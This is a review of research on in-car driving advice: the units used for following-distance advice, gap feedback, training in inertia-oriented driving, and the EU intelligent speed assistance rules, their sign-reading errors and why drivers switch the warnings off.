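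When the advice was in metres, drivers left gaps that averaged 44% too long in the simulator but only 19% too long on the motorway. The simulator recorded every gap, but the test car's radar could not detect a car more than about 160 metres ahead, and Stam replaced trials beyond that range with the group average. If one driver in 22 left six times the advised gap throughout, the simulator average would rise by about 23 percentage points. The motorway figure is probably closer to what a typical driver does. Even so, Stam had the impression that only a few people stayed within 25% of the advice in both units.

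Once drivers had chosen a gap, they held it well. Over the next 15 seconds, it typically strayed by about 0.15 seconds on the motorway and 0.21 seconds in the simulator. Reaching the gap took much longer, from an average of 29 seconds at 80 km/h to 40 seconds at 120 km/h. To shorten a gap from 3 seconds to 1.5 at 100 km/h, a driver must gain 42 metres on the car ahead, which takes about 38 seconds when driving 4 km/h faster than that car. Advice about distance therefore has to stay the same for far longer than the 10 seconds that drivers in Hasan and colleagues' study preferred for speed advice.

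An earlier field study, *Minimum and comfortable driving headways* (2001), suggests why advice in seconds produces short gaps. Drivers kept roughly the same time headway at all speeds from 50 to 100 km/h, so they evidently had some feel for it. But when they estimated the gap aloud, their answers were much too high in seconds and more accurate in metres or car lengths. A driver who thinks a 1.5-second gap is 2 seconds long will leave 1.5 seconds when told to leave 2.

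The choice of unit could affect traffic as well as safety. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV calculates that if everyone stayed 2 seconds behind the car ahead, a motorway lane would carry 3600/2 = 1,800 vehicles an hour, fewer than the 2,000 to 2,500 it carries in practice. By the same rough calculation, which ignores the length of the cars, a gap of 1.52 seconds would allow about 2,370 vehicles an hour, and a gap of 2.40 seconds would allow 1,500. Advice in metres errs on the safe side, but it could greatly reduce capacity on a full road.

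TRAIL concluded that drivers could generally follow Connected Cruise Control's advice. Stam's results fit this conclusion if following the advice only means changing the gap in the right direction, since people did leave more room when told to. Picco and colleagues tested an "increase distance" instruction, which didn't specify by how much.

How people drive in an experiment may also be a poor guide to the gaps they keep elsewhere. On the way to the motorway, Stam's participants often followed the car ahead by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, like the traffic around them. When Stam later asked them to keep their normal distance, they often left 2 to 3 seconds.

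### Learning to judge the gap

Drivers can quickly get better at keeping a given gap. In *Learning headway estimation in driving* (2007), 18 drivers practised staying 1 or 2 seconds behind the car ahead in real traffic at 50 to 100 km/h. They were poor at it at first, improved significantly after one trial with feedback, and were still better a month later. Training worked whether the gap was given in seconds, metres or car lengths. Stam gave no feedback until people had finished both tests. A driver who knows that a gap was far too short may still not know what the right one looks like, so the lack of feedback may be why the driver with the enormous errors repeated them.

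An advisory system could give such feedback itself. Risto and Martens (2014), in *Supporting driver headway choice*, tested the simplest version, a single sound when the driver crossed the advised distance. Twenty people in a simulator adjusted their gap to 2 seconds at 50, 80 and 100 km/h, sometimes by closing in and sometimes by dropping back. Ten heard the sound, and the other ten had no help.

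Without the sound, drivers were about equally accurate when closing the gap and when opening it. With the sound, they were more accurate when closing it and less accurate when opening it. The sound did not affect how well they then held the gap.

This is probably because the gap keeps changing after the sound, until the driver has matched the speed of the car ahead. Suppose a driver doing 90 km/h is closing in on a car doing 80 km/h. If the driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by another 4.7 metres, or about 0.2 seconds. A driver who is dropping back at 70 km/h has to speed up. With the same reaction time and a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the gap grows by another 10.5 metres, or almost 0.5 seconds. Drivers also have less reason to respond promptly to a growing gap, because it doesn't feel dangerous. And drivers who are waiting for a sound may stop relying on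 their own judgement, which would have led them to speed up earlier.

If this explanation is right, the sound should come earlier when the gap is opening, or the display should show the gap all the time. Saffarian, de Winter and Happee (2013), in *Enhancing Driver Car-Following Performance with a Distance and Acceleration Display*, tested a continuous display with 22 people in a simulator. It showed the time headway and the lead car's acceleration on that car's rear window. With it, drivers followed more closely and kept a steadier headway, without spending more time at less than 1 second. The display gave no advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would help drivers reach a recommended gap.

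### Letting the gap vary

A fixed gap may be the wrong advice for smoothing traffic. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 30 and 45 km/h, holding each speed for 10 seconds. A driver who keeps exactly 1.5 seconds behind has to copy every change in speed, and so passes the changes on to the cars behind. Driving at a steady 37.5 km/h would prevent this, but the gap would then vary by about 21 metres, for example from 10 metres (a headway of about 1 second) to 31 metres (about 3 seconds).

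In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025) taught 12 drivers to do this and tested them in real cars on a closed circuit in Ispra, Italy. The drivers, aged 34 on average, drove in three groups of four, with each group following two cars driven by researchers. The first car kept changing speed between 30 and 45 km/h. The second used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed and distance automatically, to amplify these changes.

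Between two drives on the same circuit, the participants took a 50- to 60-minute training course on laptops. They practised in a simple simulator and saw how their driving affected the eight virtual cars behind them. One module introduced an "anti-jam distance", a gap large enough to absorb the braking of the car ahead. On the second drive, the researchers again asked them only to follow the car in front without overtaking, and did not mention the technique. The table shows estimated averages for the nine drivers whose data survived.

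| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 7.71 m/s (27.8 km/h) | 7.80 m/s (28.1 km/h) |
| Variation in speed (standard deviation) | 2.49 m/s | 2.17 m/s |
| Average gap | 21.2 m | 26.9 m |
| Variation in gap (standard deviation) | 8.1 m | 10.5 m |
| Calculated energy use | 9.62 | 7.74 |

Average speed barely changed because a researcher's car set the pace. Speed varied 13% less, a drop that was only just statistically significant. The gap to the car ahead became longer and more variable, which was the aim of the course. The last row shows a drop of about 20% in what Mattas and colleagues present as litres of fuel. They calculated it from the cars' movements, and their formula gives energy at the wheels in kilowatt-hours per 100 km. Real fuel savings would also depend on the engine.

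The laptop test suggested a much larger effect: the variation in speed fell by 58%, from 7.59 to 3.20 m/s. The circuit had sharp bends where everyone had to slow down, so even drivers who had learned the technique well could not have kept a constant speed.

Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untrained comparison group. By the second drive, participants knew the circuit and how the car ahead tended to drive, and they could easily guess the purpose of the hour-long course on smooth driving. Drivers further back were following people who had just taken the same course, so the nine results are not independent. Their paper cites an earlier simulator experiment by Tenenboim and colleagues that had a comparison group and also found benefits. Nobody has yet tested the course in ordinary traffic.

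The technique also takes up more road. From the first participant to the last, the line of cars grew from 60 to 79 metres on average. If each car is 4.5 metres long, the average gaps in the table imply that about 17% fewer cars would pass a given point per hour. That loss may be worth it if the extra space prevents a jam. But the experiment measured only how the trained drivers drove, and a 30-metre gap on a busy motorway encourages other drivers to move in.

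### Driving behind an eco-driving car

A system could also tell drivers what the car ahead is about to do, so they can prepare. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Exploring the Effects of Vehicle Automation and Cooperative Messaging on Mixed Fleet* (2024), 80 people aged 18 to 75 followed an eco-driving car around a racetrack in Virginia, passing a traffic light 18 times. The lead car drove at 30 mph (48 km/h) where it could. It sometimes slowed for a green light that was about to turn red, or kept its speed towards a red light that was about to turn green.

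Half of the participants used adaptive cruise control and half controlled their own speed. Within each half, ten people got no messages, ten were told what the light would do, ten were told whether the car ahead would stop or keep going, and ten were told both. The messages appeared on a phone on the dashboard about 370 metres before the light, or 27 seconds at 30 mph.

Adaptive cruise control smoothed driving far more than the messages did. Drivers using it had 50 speed fluctuations in total, compared with 121 for those without it. The messages had no significant effect on how much speed varied or how people used the brake, and drivers who got them did not consistently start braking earlier. The messages did make headway slightly steadier when the car ahead kept a constant speed through a light that was green or about to turn green, reducing its variation by 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. The symbols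 for the other car's planned actions may partly explain why the messages had so little effect, because only two-thirds of the people in a preliminary test had understood them.

After each of the nine laps, participants rated their trust in the car ahead from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82 with adaptive cruise control and 78 without it. It was 77 with messages and 81 without them. These differences are small, and the type of message had no significant effect on most laps. The researchers had told everyone that the car was more highly automated than it really was, which may have raised all the ratings.

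Drivers' trust stayed high on the laps where the car slowed for a green light, although they could see no reason to slow at the time. The researchers had explained eco-driving beforehand, and the light turned red soon afterwards.

Seeing the car run a red light did reduce trust. The researchers had it do this twice, and ratings fell both times but recovered on the next lap for most groups. Among people controlling their own speed, those who had seen only the car's plans also lost trust in the messages, and their ratings fell from the mid-80s to about 50.

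Without adaptive cruise control, 6% to 20% of drivers, depending on the messages, followed the car ahead through the red light, compared with 40% to 75% of drivers with it. The Federal Highway Administration's researchers could not tell whether the drivers who followed with adaptive cruise control trusted the technology too much or felt safe because they were on a closed track. If a driver using adaptive cruise control does nothing, the car keeps following the one ahead until someone brakes.

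## Why do car owners switch off speed warnings?

EU law guarantees owners of new cars the right to switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA), whereas volunteers in a simulator usually have to put up with an adviser until the drive ends. According to *Anioł stróż z przyciskiem „off”* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, ISA became compulsory in new car models in July 2022 and in practically all new cars in July 2024. Many people therefore now get speed warnings on every trip without ever having chosen to try them.

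### What EU law requires

The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Every ISA system must show the driver the speed limit it has detected. It must also either warn a driver who exceeds that limit or control the car's speed. A warning can take one of three forms:

- a flashing symbol followed by a sound, which may be a voice
- a flashing symbol followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator
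- a stiffer accelerator alone

The symbol has to flash within 1.5 seconds of the speedometer passing the detected limit. The sound comes after 6 seconds if the car is only just over the limit, and after 3 seconds if it is 30% over. It may last no more than 5 seconds, "in order to minimise driver annoyance", and must stop at once if the driver brakes or takes their foot off the accelerator.

These warnings start later and stop sooner than the beeps that Carsten and colleagues tested in Leeds, so those results may overstate how annoying the warnings are in cars on sale today. But a car that displays the limit even when the driver isn't speeding must also play a "subtle and not-annoying" tone each time the limit changes. Manufacturers may let drivers turn this tone off permanently.

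The rule leaves little room for minor speeding. Manufacturers can allow a tolerance of up to 3%, and a reading within 1 km/h of the limit doesn't count as speeding. At a detected limit of 50 km/h, warnings therefore start by about 52 or 53 km/h. In the survey *ISA in the USA*, only a minority of drivers said they would accept a system that strict.

Drivers must be able to switch off either the whole intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system or just its warnings. Switching it back on must take no more steps than switching it off, but the rule doesn't limit the number of steps for either, so the setting can be deep in a touchscreen menu. ISA comes back on each time the driver starts the car, so an owner who never wants it has to switch it off on every trip.

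Manufacturers may also offer a mode with only the flashing symbol, or a button that ends a single warning. The button lets a driver silence a false warning and still get genuine ones later in the trip.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with ISA switched on, and how much they override it. Approval authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission in July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years. These figures would be a much better guide than any survey to how many owners switch off ISA.

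### How often do the systems get the limit wrong?

To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement covers only undamaged signs in clear view, and it does not apply in fog, heavy rain or blinding sun.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre funded by insurers, tested three cars in real traffic. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the centre measured how much of the distance each car showed the right speed limit, as the EU does, and how often it showed the right limit after a change. The least accurate car was right for 91.3% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's overall minimum, but for only 74.3% of the changes. *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) identifies the car that was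 wrong one time in four as the MG ZS. The most accurate car was right for 98.39% of the distance and 90.3% of the changes.

The two scores may differ so much because a wrong limit stays on the display only briefly. If limits changed at regular intervals, the least accurate car would have shown the wrong limit for about a third of each stretch it got wrong (8.7 / 25.7). The errors could also have fallen mostly on short stretches, such as roadworks. Either way, a car can pass the EU test and still make many mistakes when the driver needs to know the new limit.

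Three cars are too few to show how accurate ISA is in general, but some of the errors were easy to avoid. Thatcham saw cars display limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which exists on British roads.

In November 2026 the magazine Auto Express compared driver assistance in seven big-selling cars. Gibson introduces the comparison in *Car ADAS megatest* by saying that speed assistance and driver monitoring are "making car owners mad". The cars differed widely, according to Walla's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026), an Israeli news report on the test, which says two Chinese brands, Jaecoo and Leapmotor, came last and Tesla also did badly. The ranking covers driver assistance as a whole, so a low place doesn't mean a car misreads more speed limits.

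### From a misread sign to a false warning

A car can give a false speed warning even when its camera reads a sign correctly. This can happen when a driver doing the legal limit of 120 km/h on a motorway passes an 80 sign on an exit road.

1. The camera picks up the sign, and the software recognises the number 80.
2. The software has to work out whether the sign applies to the motorway or the exit. A digital map can help, but it may be out of date, or the car's satellite position may be too imprecise to tell the two roads apart. The software wrongly accepts 80 as the limit, and EU law gives it up to 2 seconds after the car passes the sign to do so.
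3. The speedometer reading is now 50% above the detected limit, so the symbol flashes within 1.5 seconds.
4. The sound starts after 3 seconds.

By then the car may be 5 seconds, or 167 metres, past the sign, and the driver may have no idea what caused the warning. The shorter delay at speeds well above the limit makes sense when someone really is driving far too fast, but it also means that a badly wrong limit triggers the sound sooner than actually speeding by a few km/h does.

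The warning sounds for at most 5 seconds if the driver ignores it. If the driver responds by lifting off the accelerator, the system must be ready to repeat the warning when they press the pedal again, so they may hear it more than once. This is reasonable when the driver is actually speeding, but when the system has misread a sign, drivers who respond to the false warning can hear it more often than drivers who ignore it.

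Some errors prevent a warning the driver should get. If the car misses a sign that lowers the limit, it keeps displaying the old limit, and a driver who is above the new limit but below the old one hears no warning.

The following example uses Thatcham's error rates to estimate how many warnings a driver would hear on a trip. It assumes that the limit changes 20 times, that half of the wrong limits are too low, that each limit that is too low lasts long enough to trigger one sound, and that the driver always keeps close to the true limit.

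| | Least accurate car | Most accurate car |
|---|---|---|
| Changes shown wrongly | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong limits per trip | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| False warnings per trip | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| False warnings in a week of ten trips | 26 | 10 |

The true numbers could be quite different. There will be fewer false warnings if the car corrects its errors within a few seconds or slow traffic keeps the driver below the wrong limit, and more if most wrong limits are too low. Errors are also likely to recur in the same places, so a commuter might get a false warning at the same exit every morning.

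How far drivers can trust a warning also depends on how often they speed. In the least accurate car, 72% of warnings (2.57 out of 3.57) would be false for someone who triggers one genuine warning per trip, compared with only 20% for someone who triggers ten. Careful drivers would therefore have the most reason to stop believing the warnings, and their low trust would be well calibrated in Lee and See's terms.

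### How many owners switch off ISA?

The surveys of 2026 don't show why car owners switch off speed warnings, although some of their figures are easy to mistake for an explanation. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 UK motorists by the polling company Censuswide for the car dealer Dick Lovett. The survey found that 21.3% disable automatic emergency braking and nearly 18% avoid lane-keeping assistance. Among owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, 25.9% never use it. Carscoops gives no figure for ISA.

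Figures for other systems are a poor substitute for data on ISA. Drivers who don't want adaptive cruise control can leave it off, but ISA comes on by itself. Emergency braking rarely acts, while ISA may sound several times on one trip. Such frequent warnings could make drivers more likely to switch ISA off, but having to do so again on every trip could discourage them.

In Germany, Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a survey in which only 35% of drivers were "very satisfied" with their assistance systems, and says that false alarms reduce acceptance. The 35% figure covers driver assistance in general, not just speed warnings.

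Interviews provide more specific evidence, but from far fewer people. *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 UK owners of cars with intervening ISA, which reduces the car's speed itself. Six always had it on, 11 used it only on some trips, and three never used it. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of owners who never use it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

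The sample also wasn't random, because Day and colleagues screened 750 people on an online research platform to find the drivers they wanted. The owners' cars dated from 2016 to 2021, before ISA was compulsory in the EU, and 11 of the owners turned it on for particular trips. Drivers who never get round to turning on an older system may also leave a newer one running if it starts automatically.

### What do drivers object to?

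Day and colleagues also interviewed 20 drivers without intervening ISA, matched to the owners by sex, driving experience and weekly mileage. The two groups had similar complaints, but those without the system worried more about losing control. The complaints fall into four kinds, each of which would need a different remedy.

**Wrong limits.** Between a quarter and half of the interviewees worried that ISA would misread signs, or had seen it happen. One owner's car read numbers on the backs of lorries and signs meant for other lanes as speed limits, and would suddenly slow from 70 mph to 50. When the system slows the car itself, an error like this can be dangerous as well as irritating, because the car behind may be close. Many of the drivers wanted an override partly for such moments.

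Seven other drivers had an ISA system from the Dutch company V-tron fitted to their own cars and used it for more than a month. They found it easy to use and thought it could reduce speeding, but it needed to be more accurate and reliable.

At least half of Day and colleagues' interviewees thought intelligent speed assistance could feel "naggy" or restrictive. One disliked the idea of "a machine telling you what you should do", and drivers in Picco and colleagues' experiment said much the same about instructions on the dashboard. This objection applies to correct warnings as well as false ones. The interviews don't make clear how much of the annoyance came from the sound, because the owners' systems also slowed the car. Replacing the beep with a flashing light might satisfy drivers who hate the sound, but it would still bother those who resent being corrected.

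At least three-quarters of the drivers without ISA disliked giving up control, compared with a quarter to a half of the owners. Some feared that the car would slow without warning the traffic behind, or that the override would respond too slowly if a lorry moved into their lane. Experience may have reassured the owners, but people who dislike such systems may also be less likely to own one. However, most owners said ISA had not been a priority when they chose their car.

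The fear of a slow override has some basis, since delay was a problem with the V-tron system. That system could also confuse other drivers of the car who weren't used to it. EU law now requires that drivers can override speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, without pushing it all the way down. A system that only warns leaves the driver in control of the car's speed, although some drivers may still feel that it interferes.

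Some drivers also fear losing control when a system does more of the driving. For *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 US drivers who had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance together for over six months. Some turned the assistance off near schools or roadworks because they doubted it would detect a hazard. Others turned it off because they enjoyed driving or would be responsible for any accident the car caused. One took over when running late because the car drove too cautiously.

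Several of these reasons also apply to ISA that intervenes, but they apply less clearly to ISA that only warns. A driver has good reason to take control from a car that might not see a child, but switching off a speed warning near a school doesn't make anyone safer.

Some owners switch off speed warnings because they don't always want to keep to the limit. About a quarter of Day and colleagues' interviewees defended their own speeding, for instance on quiet, clear roads or at night. One owner said, "I only speed when it's safe to speed", and left the assistance off when driving for pleasure. This owner would not want even a correct warning, so more accurate sign recognition would not help.

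Many drivers saw ISA as useful mainly for less skilled drivers or habitual speeders. But most also thought it would help people who speed by accident, especially in unfamiliar places or where the limit keeps changing. Half or more thought avoiding a speeding penalty was at least as important a reason to use ISA as safety. Drivers who want to avoid fines need the displayed limit to be right, so errors may put off people who would otherwise welcome ISA.

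The interviews can't show which complaint leads most people to switch off the warnings. A driver who enjoys speeding may complain about misread signs because that sounds more respectable, and someone who calls ISA naggy may be thinking of warnings that were wrong. To separate the reasons, researchers could compare how often owners switch off accurate and inaccurate systems that use the same warning sound.

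### What buyers learn in the showroom

Many owners discover ISA only after they have bought the car. Grozev, Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *The presentation of intelligent speed assistance systems in car showrooms*, surveyed 48 UK buyers of cars with intervening ISA. Only eight remembered a salesperson presenting it, 19 said nobody had, and 21 couldn't remember. Four mentioned trying it on a test drive. One buyer learned about it from the manual, when it was already on.

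All 12 salespeople whom Grozev and colleagues interviewed said they presented ISA to customers, which is very different from what the buyers reported. The salespeople probably didn't work for the buyers' dealers, and people who volunteer for an interview about ISA are likely to be keener on it than most. Buyers may also forget one feature among the many they hear about.

Even the keen salespeople didn't always let customers try the system. Their formal training often focused more on how to operate ISA than on why a driver might want it. Some raised the subject only if the customer seemed interested, and one said that safety came up after comfort, looks and fuel consumption.

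Customers again named losing control as one of their most common worries, and many were surprised when the car began to slow. To reassure them, one salesperson described ISA as "assistive, not autonomous". Others showed customers how to override it, even those who didn't plan to.

Such explanations could prevent a driver from mistaking a genuine warning for a fault, or from switching off the whole system when muting one warning would be enough. Grozev and colleagues did not test whether buyers who got a good explanation left ISA on more often. An explanation can't make up for a wrong limit, and a salesperson who promises accuracy may leave the owner more disappointed by the first error.

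### How safety organisations have responded

Safety organisations accept that the technology has flaws, but they want manufacturers to improve it, not remove it. McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, describes driver assistance as "critical but flawed" and reports that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP has vowed to make it better. Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars, so it can reward manufacturers for doing more than the law requires.

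Thatcham wants regulators to give more weight to what happens when the limit changes. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani also recommends filtering out limits that a country doesn't use, which would be simple. The display would then never show a 100 mph limit on a British road, though it could still show a plausible error such as 40 instead of 70. Salisbury notes that errors are more serious when ISA also sets the speed for adaptive cruise control, because the car may then brake or accelerate unexpectedly.

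Counting errors at each change in the speed limit would bring the official test closer to what drivers notice. But it would treat a reading that is too high the same as one that is too low, although only a reading that is too low can cause a false warning. A test of how annoying the system is could instead count false warnings per 100 km.

When the rules for Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) came out, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) urged manufacturers to go beyond the minimum requirements (*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, 2021). According to Rzeczpospolita, ETSC has cited an estimate that ISA could eventually cut road deaths in Europe by 20%, even if drivers can override it. That estimate assumes ISA is in general use, so every owner who switches it off reduces the benefit.

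To stop deliberate speeders, some British campaigners want to require speed limiters for repeat offenders, Jervis reports in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*. Their proposal came after police caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving above 40 mph in 30 mph zones. Some of the drivers Day and colleagues interviewed had suggested something similar for habitual speeders. But most interviewees opposed making everyone use ISA, and one owner warned that "rebellion kicks in" unless people are persuaded.

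## Do drivers who like the advice follow it, and does the effect last?

A questionnaire filled in after a simulator session can't show whether drivers go on to follow the advice. A few road trials lasted weeks or months, and in those trials, what drivers said about a system was often a poor guide to how they drove.

### Which beliefs predict the intention to use a system?

After a simulator session with their windscreen adviser for electric cars, Chada and colleagues asked 41 people to rate their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 4.2 that they would use the adviser regularly if their car had it, but 3.5 that they would buy it at an affordable price.

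Drivers who found the adviser more useful were more likely to intend to use it. Among drivers with the same general attitude to the adviser, those who scored one standard deviation higher on usefulness scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on intention. In a separate analysis, feeling able to use the adviser also predicted drivers' intention (0.49), while what they expected other people to think made no significant difference. Chada and colleagues did not include both usefulness and feeling able in one analysis, so we can't tell which matters more.

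The usefulness result is partly circular because one of the usefulness statements was that a car with the adviser "would be useful in my daily life". Anyone who agrees with that will probably also agree that they would use it regularly.

Chada and colleagues collected usable driving data from 34 people. With the adviser, these drivers used about 10% less energy on average, broke the speed limit 46% less and stopped at 60% fewer red lights. But they had all driven the same 13.2 km route without it first, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the road. A few drivers used more energy with the adviser. One of them found it hard to stay within the recommended speed band, and drivers who had this trouble kept switching between the accelerator and the brake. The researchers did not compare each person's answers with their own driving, so the study can't show whether the drivers who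 were keenest on the advice followed it most closely.

Al Haddad, Abouelela and colleagues, in *Drivers' acceptance of adaptive warning–monitoring systems*, also found that usefulness mattered most. In a German simulator, 60 drivers tried a system that warned them about following too closely, imminent collisions, pedestrians and phone use, and adjusted its thresholds to the conditions. According to their statistical model, a driver with average scores for usefulness and ease of use had a 64% chance of agreeing that they would continue to use the system. The chance was 18% if the usefulness score was one point lower, and 48% if the ease-of-use score was one point lower.

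The simulator also recorded how people drove with and without the warnings, but Al Haddad and colleagues analysed only the questionnaires. Their results help explain why people said they would keep the system, but do not show whether it made them drive more safely.

Intentions measured after one session are weak evidence of later use. Drivers answer questions about usefulness and intention on the same form, minutes apart, and tend to keep their answers consistent. The system is also still new to them, and they have had little time to become irritated by recurring false warnings.

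### Living with a stiff accelerator

*Drivers' Evaluations of the Active Accelerator Pedal in a Real-Life Trial* (Adell, 2007) reports on a trial in Lund, Sweden, in 2000 and 2001 that put a resisting accelerator in 281 cars for 6 to 12 months. To exceed the speed limit, drivers had to press the pedal with three to five times the usual force, and they could not switch the system off within the city. Of the 197 drivers who completed the trial, 157 answered questionnaires both after one month and at the end.

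The table compares drivers' impressions at the end of the trial with measurements of their driving. The 85th percentile is the speed a driver stays at or below 85% of the time, so it shows whether their faster driving changed.

| | What drivers reported | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 30 km/h streets | Largest reduction | Average unchanged, 85th percentile down 4% |
| Speed on 50 and 70 km/h streets | Smaller reduction | Average down about 5%, 85th percentile down about 10% |
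| Time headway | No change | Up from 1.72 to 1.89 seconds |
| Travel time | Slightly longer | No significant change |

Drivers correctly believed they had slowed down, but they thought the pedal had the most effect on 30 km/h streets, where its effect was smallest.

The effect also shrank with time. On the 50 and 70 km/h streets, drivers reported a smaller reduction at the end of the trial than after one month. Hjälmdahl's analysis of the recorded speeds, cited by Adell, also found this. The 85th-percentile figures in the table come from the later part of the trial, so the effect had not disappeared by then.

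Drivers also felt more frustrated and more rushed than without the pedal, and felt they were holding up the traffic behind them. Between the first month and the end, their stress rose and their enjoyment of driving fell further. But two-thirds of the drivers had some technical trouble with the system. The others, about 47 drivers, reported no significant increase in effort, frustration, stress or irritation, though a small increase could have been missed in so few drivers.

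Before the trial, 198 of the 278 drivers who gave an opinion favoured a pedal that resists speeding, and 41 opposed it. Opponents reported pushing through the resistance somewhat more often, though the evidence for this is weak. On 30 km/h streets, supporters felt the pedal's effect grow over time, while opponents felt it shrink. Liking the system may have helped the effect last, but these are the impressions of the same drivers who misjudged where they had slowed down. Opponents were no more likely to drop out, with about two-thirds of each group finishing the trial.

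Outside the city, where using the pedal was optional, observers noticed that drivers began forgetting to adjust their speed when the limit changed. They had apparently come to rely on the pedal to signal the change.

### Six weeks with a speed limiter

A Dutch trial in Tilburg tested a stricter system, which cut the fuel supply when the car passed the speed limit. Drivers could override it with an emergency button. *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) tracked the opinions of 120 drivers, who each used one of the 20 test cars for six weeks. It does not report their speeds, but these would be weak evidence of willingness to comply because the car enforced the limit.

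Four months before the trial, 84% of the drivers were in favour of the system. Support fell to 73% shortly before they got the car and to 65% while they were driving it. Two months after they gave it back, support was 68%. About half of the fall came before they had driven the car, so experience with the system can't explain all of it.

Support also fell to about 65% among people in the same district who never drove a test car. The researchers had randomly chosen which households got the cars, so the two groups should have been similar. In the rest of Tilburg and in other towns, support started at about 54% and fell to between 41% and 45%.

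Katteler suggests that information about the trial and attention from the researchers raised the early support figures in the test district. This resembles the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory near Chicago where output rose, apparently because workers knew they were getting attention. The novelty then wore off. A survey taken only at the start would have overstated later support by almost 20 percentage points.

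Katteler concludes that experience with the system makes people more likely to accept it. Living in the test district may have increased acceptance, but driving the car made no visible further difference. With 120 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 12 points.

Although the share of drivers in favour had fallen, 58% said the experience had made them appreciate the system more, and 15% said less. Some mild supporters may have become keen ones, but people are also unreliable judges of how their own opinions have changed.

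### Is it better to warn or to intervene?

Before the Dutch trial, the researchers asked 17 people with a professional interest in it to predict what drivers would think. Nine expected at most 35% of drivers to accept the limiter, and ten expected drivers to prefer a system that only gives information. Almost half of the drivers surveyed preferred the limiter, a third preferred information and a fifth the resisting pedal. These drivers had heard about the limiter or tried it, and drivers elsewhere may see it differently.

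British professionals are still divided on whether intelligent speed assistance (ISA) should intervene or only advise. For *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (2024), Day, Norman and colleagues interviewed 60 people from road safety, the police, insurance, driver training, car manufacturing, government and motoring organisations. According to the abstract, a third preferred intervening ISA and a third advisory ISA. But the list of participants shows 29 in favour of intervening ISA, 18 of advisory ISA (four of them only as a first step) and 13 unsure.

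Of the 20 people from road safety and the police, 14 chose intervening ISA, compared with only 3 of the 12 from manufacturing and technology. Supporters argued that drivers can ignore a warning. Critics worried that cars might slow down after misreading a sign, and that drivers might feel restricted when overtaking.

The argument for ISA that intervenes is that it could prevent more injuries than a warning. Day and colleagues cite an estimate by Lai and colleagues that ISA in every car could reduce serious injuries by up to 29% if it intervened and drivers could not override it, by 12% if they could, and by 3% if it only warned them. By this estimate, letting drivers override the system would remove more than half of the benefit, but what remained would still be four times the benefit of a warning.

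By these estimates, an overridable intervening system that a quarter of drivers left on would prevent as many injuries as a warning that everybody left on (12% × 0.25 = 3%). This assumes that the benefit is proportional to the number of drivers using the system. In practice the share would probably have to be higher than a quarter, because the drivers who leave the system on are likely to be those who speed least.

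About half of the people who preferred intervening ISA thought warnings would have to come first, so that the public could learn to trust the technology. Starting with warnings could backfire if they are often wrong, or if drivers find them more annoying than a limiter, as drivers did in the Leeds simulator.

### Paying drivers to slow down

The Groningen experiment with dashboard feedback suggested that speeding depends mainly on drivers' motivation, but it did not try to change that motivation. In *The Effects of External Motivation and Real-Time Automated Feedback on Speeding Behavior*, Reagan, Bliss and colleagues (2013) tried to change it with a money incentive and compared the incentive with a warning.

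Fifty drivers in and around Kalamazoo, Michigan, with an average age of 28, used research cars for their everyday trips for four weeks. The researchers kept only people who sped regularly in the first week. The warning sounded and flashed the speed limit when a driver was at least 5 mph over it. The incentive was a $25 bonus that shrank by 3 cents for every 6 seconds a driver spent 5 to 8 mph over the limit, and by 6 cents at higher speeds. At those rates, 83 minutes of milder speeding or 42 minutes of faster speeding would use up the bonus. Drivers saw how much was left only when they turned the ignition on or off.

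Twenty drivers had the bonus for two weeks, with the warning switched on for one of those weeks. Another 20 had only the warning, for one week, and 10 had neither. The table shows how the drivers with the bonus behaved.

| | Time at or below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| First week, no bonus or warning | 68.9% |
| Bonus and warning | 83.1% |
| Bonus only | 81.9% |
| Last week, no bonus or warning | 71.0% |

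The bonus worked about as well without the warning as with it. These drivers could evidently tell when they were speeding, and slowed down once it cost them money. But the bonus left little serious speeding for the warning to prevent, so the warning could still have had a small effect of its own. Most of the improvement disappeared when the bonus ended.

The warning by itself did not significantly change how much time drivers spent within the limit. It modestly reduced speeding of 5 mph or more over the limit, but on 35 mph roads drivers spent more time at 1 to 4 mph over, apparently because they slowed just enough to keep the warning from sounding.

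Reagan and colleagues had expected the warning to have a larger effect. They cite a large Swedish trial in which several kinds of ISA reduced speeding by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect was smaller when measured again later, but still significant. They suggest that American drivers may see speeding as more normal than Swedish drivers do. The warning was also active for only a week, mostly on roads the drivers already knew, where they needed less reminding of the limit.

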